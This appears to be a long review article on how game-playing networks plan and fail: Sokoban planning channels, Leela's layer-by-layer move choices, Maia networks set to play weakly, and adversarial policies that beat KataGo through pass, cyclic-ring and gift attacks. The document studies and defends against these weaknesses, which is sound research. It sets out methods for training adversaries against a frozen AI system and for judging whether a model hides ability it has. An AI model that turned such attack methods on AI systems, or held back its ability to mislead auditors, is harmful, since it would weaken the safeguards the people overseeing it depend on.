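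### The mechanism in the weights

A year later, members of the same group read the network's weights directly and came to a different view. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the 96 channels store the plan. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37.

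The network starts a plan by activating path channels next to the boxes and the targets. Small sets of weights, the same at every square, then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. A path tends to continue straight and turns when the way is blocked. If it runs into a wall, negative activations from the wall spread back along it and weaken it until another path can take over. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

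The researchers tested the backtracking step by making the negative activations positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the edit prevented the path from weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9 percent of cases in channels for the next few moves, where negative activations also have other functions.

The network chooses between two complete paths in a way that is less like a textbook search. It usually takes the shorter path, but only because shorter paths connect sooner. When the researchers started the network with two partial plans, for routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of completion, it chose the longer route. So the network does generate competing paths and eliminate bad ones, but it doesn't calculate and compare their lengths. Whether this counts as search under the 2024 definition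 depends on how strictly one reads "evaluating".

Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They found the same main components in four more networks trained from different starting values. Their account doesn't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can needlessly change the plan.

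| Study | Are future moves represented? | Do they affect the output? | Does a general search run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues (Leela) | Yes, the third move in selected puzzles | Yes | Not tested |
| Cruz (Leela) | Yes, clearly to the fifth move and barely to the seventh | Yes, depending on the type of puzzle | Unresolved; two lines at once in some puzzles |
| Bush and colleagues (Sokoban) | Yes, whole routes | Yes | Probably, from examples of plans under revision |
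| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 (Sokoban) | Yes, about 50 steps ahead | Yes | Probably not, with low confidence |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 (Sokoban) | Yes, in identified channels | Yes | Largely yes, traced to the weights |

### A large collection of pattern rules

The rival explanation is that the network has learned very many rules that link board patterns directly to good moves. Single neurons can work like this. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives an example from earlier work on Othello-GPT. One neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when the last move was to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. With enough rules of this kind, a network could keep track of most boards without a general procedure for turning over discs.

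Much of the evidence on Leela fits such rules. In the puzzle above, a rule might prefer the knight move whenever a knight on g6 forces a pawn to capture it, a rook can reach h4 and nothing blocks the file. A network with this rule would have to move information from h4 to g6, so patching h4 or cutting the connection would do the same damage. The probe might also succeed if the network marks h4 as a good square for a rook. The experiment with the piece heads is harder to explain this way because it suggests that the network computes what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached, though a rule could include that as one more condition.

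The two explanations are also more similar than they sound. The Sokoban agent's search consists of simple local rules, such as extending a path by one square in the same direction. These rules form a procedure because the result of one becomes the input of the next, so a few rules can produce routes that never occurred in training. A researcher could therefore tell the explanations apart in Leela by changing an intermediate step and seeing whether the later steps adjust. In the knight puzzle, this might mean editing the activations so that a different pawn captures on g6, then checking whether the network's preferred third move changes accordingly. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz reports such a test. In the Sokoban studies, researchers did the equivalent by editing the start of a route, and the agent planned the rest.

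Another test is to give the network more computation, which should help if it is searching but not if it is looking up answers. The Sokoban agent solves 4.7 percent more levels when given six thinking steps. This test doesn't apply to Leela's policy network, which always uses the same 15 layers.

A general procedure should also treat equivalent positions alike. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe and compared their moves on rotated and reflected versions of the same board. The models chose corresponding moves only about 57 percent of the time, whether or not training had included those boards, even though the best model was fairly accurate. This suggests the models relied on patterns in the prompt's text. The result isn't conclusive, because tic-tac-toe positions often have several equally good moves, and a search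 could break such ties differently on a rotated board.

The most direct test for look-ahead is to give the network positions unlike any in its training. The Sokoban agent was trained on 10×10 grids, and on much larger ones its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the agent solved a 40×40 level. (The main text of the 2025 paper gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at that setting.) Strengthening those weights would not have made a collection of memorised routes usable on a larger grid.

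The results in chess are mixed. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a searchless network with 270 million parameters on Stockfish's moves. They removed all positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three queens, from the training data, then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones.

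| Positions | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| More pieces of one type than at the start of a game | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network still followed the rules well, but its moves were worse. Part of this decline is an artefact of comparing its moves with Stockfish's, since a side with 15 knights has many good moves and Stockfish picks only one. In puzzles with promoted pieces, where usually only one move is right, the network fully solved 54.7 percent, compared with 58.8 percent of ordinary puzzles. That is better than one would expect if it relied on stored positions, though a board with a third queen may still contain mostly familiar patterns.

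A network that fails on the strangest boards may still be searching internally, because a search that relies on learned judgement will choose badly when that judgement is wrong. Forced checkmates on such boards would be a clearer test. If accuracy depended mainly on how many moves the mate took and hardly at all on how strange the board looked, the result would be hard to explain with pattern rules.

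## Networks that hold the better move and play another

Leela's policy network sometimes favours a winning move in its middle layers and then plays a losing one. An auditor who sees only the final move would conclude that the network missed the win. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) introduced a way to read a move choice from each of Leela's layers. The 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applies it to 8,648 puzzles that an earlier layer solves and the final layer gets wrong.

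### The logit lens

Their method adapts the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total of activations. An output stage converts the final total into a raw score, or logit, for each option, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same output stage to the total after an earlier layer. For instance, the earlier layers of the language model GPT-2 favoured "million" after the words "model with 175", but its final prediction was a comma.

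The logit lens works as long as the layers encode information in roughly the same way, which isn't guaranteed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for some language models, and proposed the tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. Sandmann and colleagues decided against the tuned lens because this training would penalise the disagreements between layers that they wanted to find.

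Leela needed a different adaptation because it rescales the running total h after every addition:

h ← normalise(2.34 · h + result of the next step)

The researchers read Leela's choice at a given layer by setting the results of all later steps to zero, keeping the rescaling but removing the constants that the later layers add. Keeping the constants in the rescaling steps would change the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Leela's policy head then converts the activations of all 64 squares into move probabilities.

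This lets every layer play chess. The researchers played the layers against one another, with each layer always making the move it gave the highest probability. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Read after layer | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

The last three layers add about 1,150 points, more than the first twelve. The last layer alone adds 598, so the full network would score about 97 percent against its second-to-last layer.

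Leela's playing strength rises almost steadily from layer to layer, but its early rankings of moves are negatively correlated with the final ranking, and the correlation stays low until about layer 12. In GPT-2, the same correlation rises almost evenly. Leela often changes its preferred move late, usually for the better.

### Solved in the middle, lost at the end

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an earlier layer solves it but the full network does not. The network solves 88.6 percent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Their figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 are forgotten, or roughly two in five of the network's failures. They also compared 8,648 forgotten puzzles from a larger collection with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

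In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player is at some point further behind in material than at the start. The solution nearly always starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent of cases.

In one example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. According to Stockfish, every other move leaves Black more than four pawns behind. The table shows the probabilities in the last four layers.

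| Black's move | Layer 11 (%) | Layer 12 (%) | Layer 13 (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

The value head gives Black a 99.8 percent chance of winning after the capture and a 0.3 percent chance after the queen move to c8. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move higher.

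It would be easy to read too much into this figure. It compares positions after a move, so it gives the network one move of look-ahead. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6 percent, compared with 75.6 percent once the correct move is on the board. The low figure is consistent with the policy. If the value head predicts how games will go when this policy chooses the moves, its value V for a position should be close to

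Σ π(m) · V(position after m)

where π(m) is the probability of move m. For the forgotten puzzles, this sum gives a winning chance of 23.0 percent. More than half of that comes from the correct move, to which the policy still gives 16.9 percent on average.

Comparing the policy's move with the best-valued move is useful to an auditor because it doesn't require access to the inner layers. A large gap between the two marks a position worth checking.

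### Is the look-ahead broken?

One possible explanation for forgotten puzzles is that the look-ahead Jenner and colleagues found in Leela fails in them. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating those experiments. They could apply activation patching to 5,597 of the puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the target square of the third move did more damage than 95 percent of patches to random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9 percent of the puzzles.

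Head 12 in layer 12 also still carried information from the third move's square back to the first. In 61.6 percent of the puzzles, cutting this connection did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 together. In the example with the queen capture, cutting it reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Probes found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

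These results show that look-ahead is running, but an earlier layer may have found the right move for a simpler reason. Leela's early layers favour captures, and a layer that favours captures and checks will solve many of these puzzles without calculating. In the same example, layer 0 gives the winning capture 45.7 percent and already counts as solving the puzzle, but it gives another 52 percent to three other queen captures, all of which lose badly.

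The researchers therefore tested whether the earlier answer depends on look-ahead, using the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead is present and layer 13 still ranks the correct move first. Cutting the connection in head 12 changed layer 13's top move in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, while cutting the strongest other connection in the head changed it in only 5.8 percent. When they also cut a similar connection in a head one layer later, the figures rose to 44.4 and 7.5 percent.

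Information may travel by other routes too, so these figures are lower bounds. They are good evidence that Leela often calculates the winning line and then plays something else. For the rest of the forgotten puzzles, it is unclear whether the network had calculated the right answer before losing it or had only found it by luck.

An auditor could therefore have found Leela's look-ahead mechanism, confirmed that it was working, and still predicted the wrong move. The mechanism is one of several influences on the output, and the auditor also has to know how strong the others are.

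### Steering against safe play

To find out what overrides the look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues measured what each layer's preferred moves do to Stockfish 8's evaluation terms. For a term c, such as king safety, a layer's preference is

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c after m − c before m)

where π(m) is now the probability that the layer gives to move m. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The last layers shifted towards moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

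If this caution causes the errors, weakening it should bring back the correct moves. The researchers computed the direction in the activations that most increases the full network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. At layer 13, they shifted the activations in the opposite direction by half their average length. They used the general puzzle set to choose the layer, the concept and the size of the shift, then tested that setting on the forgotten puzzles outside the set, where it restored the correct move in 71.7 percent.

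On the general set, the steered network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. This raised its score from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, a clearly larger gain than steering in random directions produced.

Some of this gain has little to do with forgotten answers, because with steering the network also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering makes the network play more aggressively, which puzzles reward. The researchers tested whether the safety concepts only stand for types of move, such as captures and checks. Move type explains part of the effect, but three of the four concepts worked better than it would predict.

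The clearest evidence for a late override comes from steering the network much earlier, at layer 2, towards moves that expose the opponent's king. This recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In these puzzles, the probability of the correct move hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement came from the final layer. So steering mostly kept the final layer from discarding a correct move the network already had.

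The 129 lost puzzles are probably a poor guide to how much steering would weaken normal play. Puzzles are positions where a forcing move wins, whereas caution is sensible in most ordinary positions. The puzzle-trained network in *Beyond Search-Imitation* became much weaker at ordinary chess, and steering might have a similar effect.

Sandmann and colleagues also state several limits. They don't know how the network implements its caution. They found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but ran the causal tests on only one. Stockfish's terms are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and the measurements cover only the immediate effect of a move. All of Leela's transformers rescale their activations in the same way, so the results may be due to that design as much as to chess. The mate in one that Leela rated at 28.8 percent, apparently because it overvalued a defensive pawn,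 fits the same pattern but is a single case.

### What training asked for, and how much search repairs

Leela's policy learns to predict how a search distributes its visits among moves, not to solve puzzles. If the search used in training also favoured the quiet moves, the network would be doing what it was trained to do. The researchers tested this by running the original self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, using a median of 861 visits. On average, 93.1 percent of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of the puzzles.

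Training would therefore have pushed the network toward the solution if these positions had come up. Measured by the same objective, layer 13 was closer to the target than the final layer in 77.5 percent of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3 percent of solved ones. So the final layer usually improves the answer but makes it worse in a particular kind of position. The researchers attribute this to caution that the network learned from ordinary games and applies to rare positions where caution is wrong. In a single pass, the network can't check whether that caution suits the position on the board.

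Explicit search can recover the better move. The table shows how often Leela plays the correct first move in forgotten puzzles when its search uses priors from the final layer and when it uses priors from layer 13.

| Search steps | Priors from the final layer (%) | Priors from layer 13 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
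| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 |

With one step, the program plays the policy's top-ranked move, so the score of zero follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles. Eight steps correct more than half of the errors, and 128 steps correct 92 percent. The final layer increases the number of steps needed, since a search using layer 13's priors does almost as well with 8 steps as the normal search does with 32.

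The search can recover because the value head usually rates the position as winning once the correct move has been played. In 49 puzzles, even the training search ranked another move higher, although Stockfish confirms that the solution wins. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the solution as lost, so the search made few visits to it.

### Chess networks that imitate weaker players

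A network can also play badly because someone has set it to. The Maia networks predict the moves of human players at a chosen rating, including their mistakes. The rating is an input, so researchers can compare a weak and a strong setting on the same position without changing the network's parameters.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether Maia-2 has less chess knowledge available at its low settings or uses it differently. They collected 1.15 million positions in which the lowest setting blunders and the higher settings find the best move. They trained probes for 172 concepts at each of the 11 rating levels. The concepts are simple facts about the board, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces, or whether a piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders.

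The probes were about 96 percent accurate on average, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points between settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest.

Maia-2's architecture makes this stability less surprising. The network first processes the board without the rating. The rating enters only later, in two transformer blocks that add to the existing activations instead of replacing them. Information about threats can therefore pass through at any rating setting, whether or not the network uses it.

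The second experiment tests whether the low setting's activations can support better moves. Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final output layer, which holds 8.2 percent of the parameters, separately for each of 71 concepts. The table shows how often the network then chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Original (%) | Steered towards the concept's features (%) | Retrained output layer (%) |
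|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

An output layer trained only on activations from the highest setting can't have learned to correct the particular errors in low-setting activations, yet it reached 80.0 percent at the lowest setting. Steering required no retraining, and amplifying random features instead raised the lowest group only to 16.3 percent.

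The jump to 82.8 percent probably overstates the knowledge available to the network at the low setting. The researchers trained each output layer only on positions where the best move deals with one concept, such as a threatened piece on e5. By selecting those positions, they had already identified e5 as the square that mattered, so the layer didn't have to. On positions chosen for other concepts, the retrained layers did worse than the original network at all but the lowest settings. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the recovered knowledge is specific to each concept. It also means that no single retrained layer made the weak player strong overall.

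So at low settings the network retains the facts that better moves depend on, and a small change to the network is enough to make it act on them. It is still unclear whether it also retains the judgement of which fact matters. Jiao and colleagues point out that the study doesn't cover plans of several moves either.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined where the computation takes place in Maia-3, which has 8 layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman switched off one head at a time and measured how much the score of a given move changed. If mₗ is the total change caused by the heads in layer l, the average depth of the computation is

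Σ l · mₗ / Σ mₗ

This average moved deeper at every step as the rating input rose from 700 to 2500. It moved by 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks.

The computation behind blunders also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper at higher settings, even though blunders became less likely, so the shift doesn't merely reflect growing confidence in good moves. It doesn't depend on the length of the calculation either, since mates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts.

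For the knight attacks, one head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every setting. At the top setting, two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much as at the bottom setting, and together accounted for 30 percent of the total. The stronger settings seem to keep the early computation and add later ones. This fits the results for Maia-2, although the two studies use different networks and measures. Litman's main results also come from a single network with 23 million parameters.

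An auditor who mapped Maia-3's heads at a low rating would have underestimated two of the heads that matter most at a high rating. A description of a network's mechanism may not hold for settings the auditor didn't test.

### From a wrong move to a missing ability

When Leela or Maia-2 plays a losing move, the auditor can't conclude that the network is unable to find the winning one. A small amount of search, or a shift in the activations at one layer, often leads Leela to play the winning move, and a different rating input does the same for Maia-2. Jiao and colleagues therefore suggest testing a model under several settings and with small interventions before concluding that it can't do something. They don't claim that language models have hidden knowledge in the same way, or that a weak answer indicates deliberate concealment.

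An auditor can just as easily make the opposite error of trusting an earlier layer too much. With 15 layers, one will often rank the right move first, but only someone who already knows the answer can tell which. Layer 13 has the right first move in 43.7 percent of forgotten puzzles, but the wrong one in 23.3 percent of the puzzles the full network solves. If these rates hold in the general set, layer 13 is right and the final layer wrong in about 200 puzzles, and the reverse is true in about 2,000. An auditor who trusted layer 13 whenever the two disagreed would then be wrong far more often than right.

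In chess, an auditor can check both moves with a search or another engine. Where no such check exists, the auditor can use disagreements between layers to decide which cases to investigate, but not which answer is correct.

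## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs, and why repairs failed

Search solves most of the puzzles that Leela's final layer gets wrong. It helps much less when the value network misjudges a whole class of positions. In the best-documented case, Go programs stronger than any professional have repeatedly lost to an opponent that amateurs beat easily.

The attacks depend on a few rules of Go. Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate holes, called eyes, is alive, because the opponent may not play into one eye while the other is open. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, even if it is still on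 the board.

Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores the points that their stones occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained an adversary, a program that learns to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. The victim was KataGo, running its strongest well-tested network as of mid-2022. The researchers froze the network so that it could not learn from its losses.

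The adversary was trained much as AlphaZero was, but it played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from positions where it had the move, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. In its tree search, it chose its own moves by the usual selection rule but drew KataGo's moves from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. An ordinary search assumes strong replies and drops any plan they would refute, but this search kept such a plan if KataGo was likely to reply badly.

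The researchers had to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, but they did not need its parameters. The adversary's network was small, with 6 blocks of layers against KataGo's 40, and started with random parameters. At first it would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so the researchers started it against early networks from KataGo's training and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. In the longer of two training runs, they then increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

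### The pass attack and the dispute over rules

The first adversary trained only against KataGo running without search, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games. It secured one corner and left stones scattered through the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, giving KataGo a huge win. But the researchers used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go. Under this version, a player has to capture dead stones to get the points around them, except inside provably safe territory. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

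In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent. Its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

Some critics suspected that KataGo was following human custom, under which it had already won. The researchers reply that they had switched off every option that makes KataGo pass as humans do. KataGo's network also receives the rules as input, and its developer estimates that between a few percent and 20 percent of its training games used these or very similar rules. KataGo therefore made a real mistake under the rules it was given. The critics are right, though, that the mistake concerned how the game is scored, as KataGo correctly judged which stones were dead.

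A small amount of search removes this error. An adversary that also simulated KataGo's search won 88 percent of games when KataGo used 8 visits, 8 percent at 16 visits, and none at 32. Two passes in a row end the game, so a search that tries passing soon reaches a finished game, which the program scores exactly instead of using the network's estimate.

The researchers also patched the weakness by hand, forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had a legal move outside its own safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games of a new test. But the patch created a new weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whichever player moves first loses stones, and a program that may not pass has to move first. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs, and beat the patched KataGo but not the original.

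### A ring that looks safe

The researchers then repeated the training against the patched KataGo. The new adversary won in a completely different way, which they call the cyclic attack.

In one analysed game, the adversary plays White against KataGo, which plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. White plays poorly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its own winning chances at over 90 percent. At move 20 White begins to build a small group that looks dead. Black surrounds it and takes most of the centre. Starting at move 74, White spends more than a hundred moves enclosing the black stones that surround the small group.

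A closed ring of connected black stones now surrounds a small white group, and a looser ring of white stones outside it cuts the black ring off from Black's other groups. Black can still save the ring easily, for instance by capturing the small white group, which has few liberties. A person who has played for a few months might find the saving move, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere. White's move 189 makes a rescue impossible, and White eventually captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

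The fight is a race to capture first. In a simplified example, Black needs 3 more moves to capture the middle group, White needs 5 to capture the ring, and it is Black's turn. Black can play elsewhere twice and still win, because White then needs 3 moves and Black moves first. If Black plays elsewhere a third time, White needs only 2 and wins. A player who mistakenly thought White needed 10 moves would keep playing elsewhere until it was too late.

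David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network miscounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. A network with many layers can count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. KataGo would then rate every ring as very safe, however few liberties it has.

There is good evidence that the ring shape causes the misjudgement, though nobody has confirmed the counting error itself. When the researchers broke the ring by changing one or two stones, while keeping the liberties, the status of the groups and the best moves the same, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. A few channels in layer 26 also differed strongly between the two versions of a position, but hardly differed when the ring was already broken in both. The same channels changed when KataGo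 later trained on such positions. The researchers did not test whether editing these channels would change the evaluation, so the channels may only reflect an error from an earlier layer.

In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. An auditor who relied on this estimate would have had no warning. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years without anyone exploiting the weakness, and the researchers learned of it only from their adversary's games.

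### Results by search effort

The table shows how many games the cyclic adversary won, using 600 visits per move itself.

| KataGo's visits per move | With the passing patch | Without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | not tested | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | not tested | 36 of 50 |

With only 50 games played, the adversary's true win rate against a program using 10 million visits per move could be from about 58 to 84 percent. At that setting, the program takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary did not benefit from more search of its own and did best with between 128 and 600 visits.

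The adversary is otherwise a weak player. It played more than 2,300 games on the public Go server KGS and settled at novice level, and a novice on the research team also beat it.

The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings, without any further training. These rates are low, partly because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, but the best professionals almost never win such games. People can transfer the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program available on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap so large that a professional who received it would practically never lose to anyone. Others have used the attack against more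 programs, and the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable.

In chess, an auditor can check a doubtful position effectively by showing it to a different strong engine. The same check could have failed in Go, because a second engine might well have shared KataGo's error about the ring, and its agreement would have looked like confirmation.

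### Why more search helps so little

The network's estimate for position i, which the search averages with many others, can be split into three parts:

vᵢ = tᵢ + b + eᵢ

Here tᵢ is the true value, b is an error that all the positions share, and eᵢ is an error peculiar to that position. Over N positions, the error of the average is

b + (e₁ + … + e_N) / N

If the separate errors are independent and typically of size σ, the second part is about σ / √N. With σ = 0.4, it falls from 0.04 after 100 visits to 0.004 after 10,000. The shared error b doesn't shrink. For a doomed ring it is close to 2, because the true value is −1 but a network that estimates a 99 percent chance of winning returns +0.98.

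The search gets rid of b only where it follows a line until White has captured the ring, because the ring is then no longer on the board to mislead the network. One such line is not enough. If a share q of the visits below a move reach positions after the capture, the average is about

0.98 · (1 − q) − q

which stays positive until q is nearly one half. Meanwhile almost every black move appears to win, and when all moves look equally good, the visits follow the priors. A saving move with a prior of 0.002 would get about 2 visits in every 1,000.

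How far ahead the search has to look depends on the adversary. For ten games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, the team found the last position in which it could still have won. KataGo preferred a winning move in 2 of these positions with 5,000 visits, in 5 with 50,000, and in 8 with 500,000, so more search did help here.

But these games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final version sets deeper traps. The team compared 25 wins against a low-search KataGo with 25 wins against KataGo at 10 million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it in the low-search games, and 8.4 moves after in the high-search games. If each player has three plausible choices per turn, two extra moves multiply the number of lines by nine. The team also took five decisive positions from games that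 KataGo had lost with 1 million visits. Given 1 billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

### What "superhuman" means

If a strong amateur can beat these programs, they may never have been superhuman, as the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues. The case that they are superhuman rests on ratings. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that the program it attacked would be rated about 4,500 with 512 visits, on a list where the best human had 3,845.

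That estimate chains together several comparisons between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against top professionals. It assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. The adversary breaks this assumption, since it beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary. The estimate is probably still sound for predicting results against opponents who play ordinary good Go.

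In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two, as 권 reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He used ordinary strategy in the second game, choosing an opening that filled much of the board early and then protecting his lead. Shin thus needed a two-stone handicap to win, whereas Pelrine could give away nine stones and still win with the cyclic attack.

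*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, defines a stricter standard. A system is "human-robust" if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person could take over, without hindsight, and reliably get a much better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't have to predict where the system will fail. KataGo is superhuman on average but fails this test badly, because an amateur who took over before the ring was lost could nearly always save it.

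### Training KataGo on the attack

KataGo's developers had dealt with earlier weaknesses one at a time. They had added ladders and liberty counts to the network's input, and many variations of one very complicated opening to the training data. In December 2022 they began to do something similar for the cyclic attack, starting about 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions with rings. These included pairs of positions that Wu had prepared by hand, in which the same group had different numbers of liberties.

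This repair worked against the original adversary, which won only 118 of 2,000 games against the May 2023 network without search and none of 400 with search. But its creators then trained it further against the new networks, using the equivalent of about 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured a ring, but now built it at the middle of one side instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97 to 56 percent, so the two networks apparently misjudge somewhat different rings.

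Tseng and colleagues attacked the networks of December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on ring positions for much longer. A new cyclic adversary beat the December network in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and in 27 percent at 65,536.

The gift attack exploits another weakness, unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly places a second stone next to a single stone that is in danger, and the adversary captures both with one stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but doing so would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The lost exchange revives a dead group of the adversary's. The attack works only because of this rule, even though KataGo's input marks the moves the rule forbids. The adversary won 91 percent of games this way when KataGo used 512 visits.

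The gift attack quickly loses effectiveness above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could reproduce it against KataGo without search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. The consequences of the mistake follow within a small, fixed number of moves, so a moderately deep search finds them. In the cyclic attack, the adversary can lengthen this delay almost at will.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. After 293 GPU-days of additional training, it beat the May network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Pelrine reproduced this attack by hand against the December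 network at 4,096 visits, succeeding on his third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers trained it against attacks that others had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by training KataGo and an adversary in turn. In each round, they first trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the current adversary. KataGo played 18 percent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its general strength. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

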